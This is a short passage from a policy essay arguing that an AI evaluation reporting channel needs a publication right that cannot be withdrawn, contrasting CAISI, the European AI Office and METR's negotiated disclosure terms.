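A reporting channel can make buried findings public only if the recipient may publish something. CAISI had the access, the staff and the results, and it still went quiet in June 2026 when officials told it to stop. The European AI Office receives nearly complete reports but has to keep them confidential. A recipient would need the disclosure right that METR negotiated in the autumn, in a form that neither the company nor the White House could withdraw after seeing the result. Its statements could be as short as METR's redaction notes, which are a paragraph or two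 long and reveal no dangerous detail.
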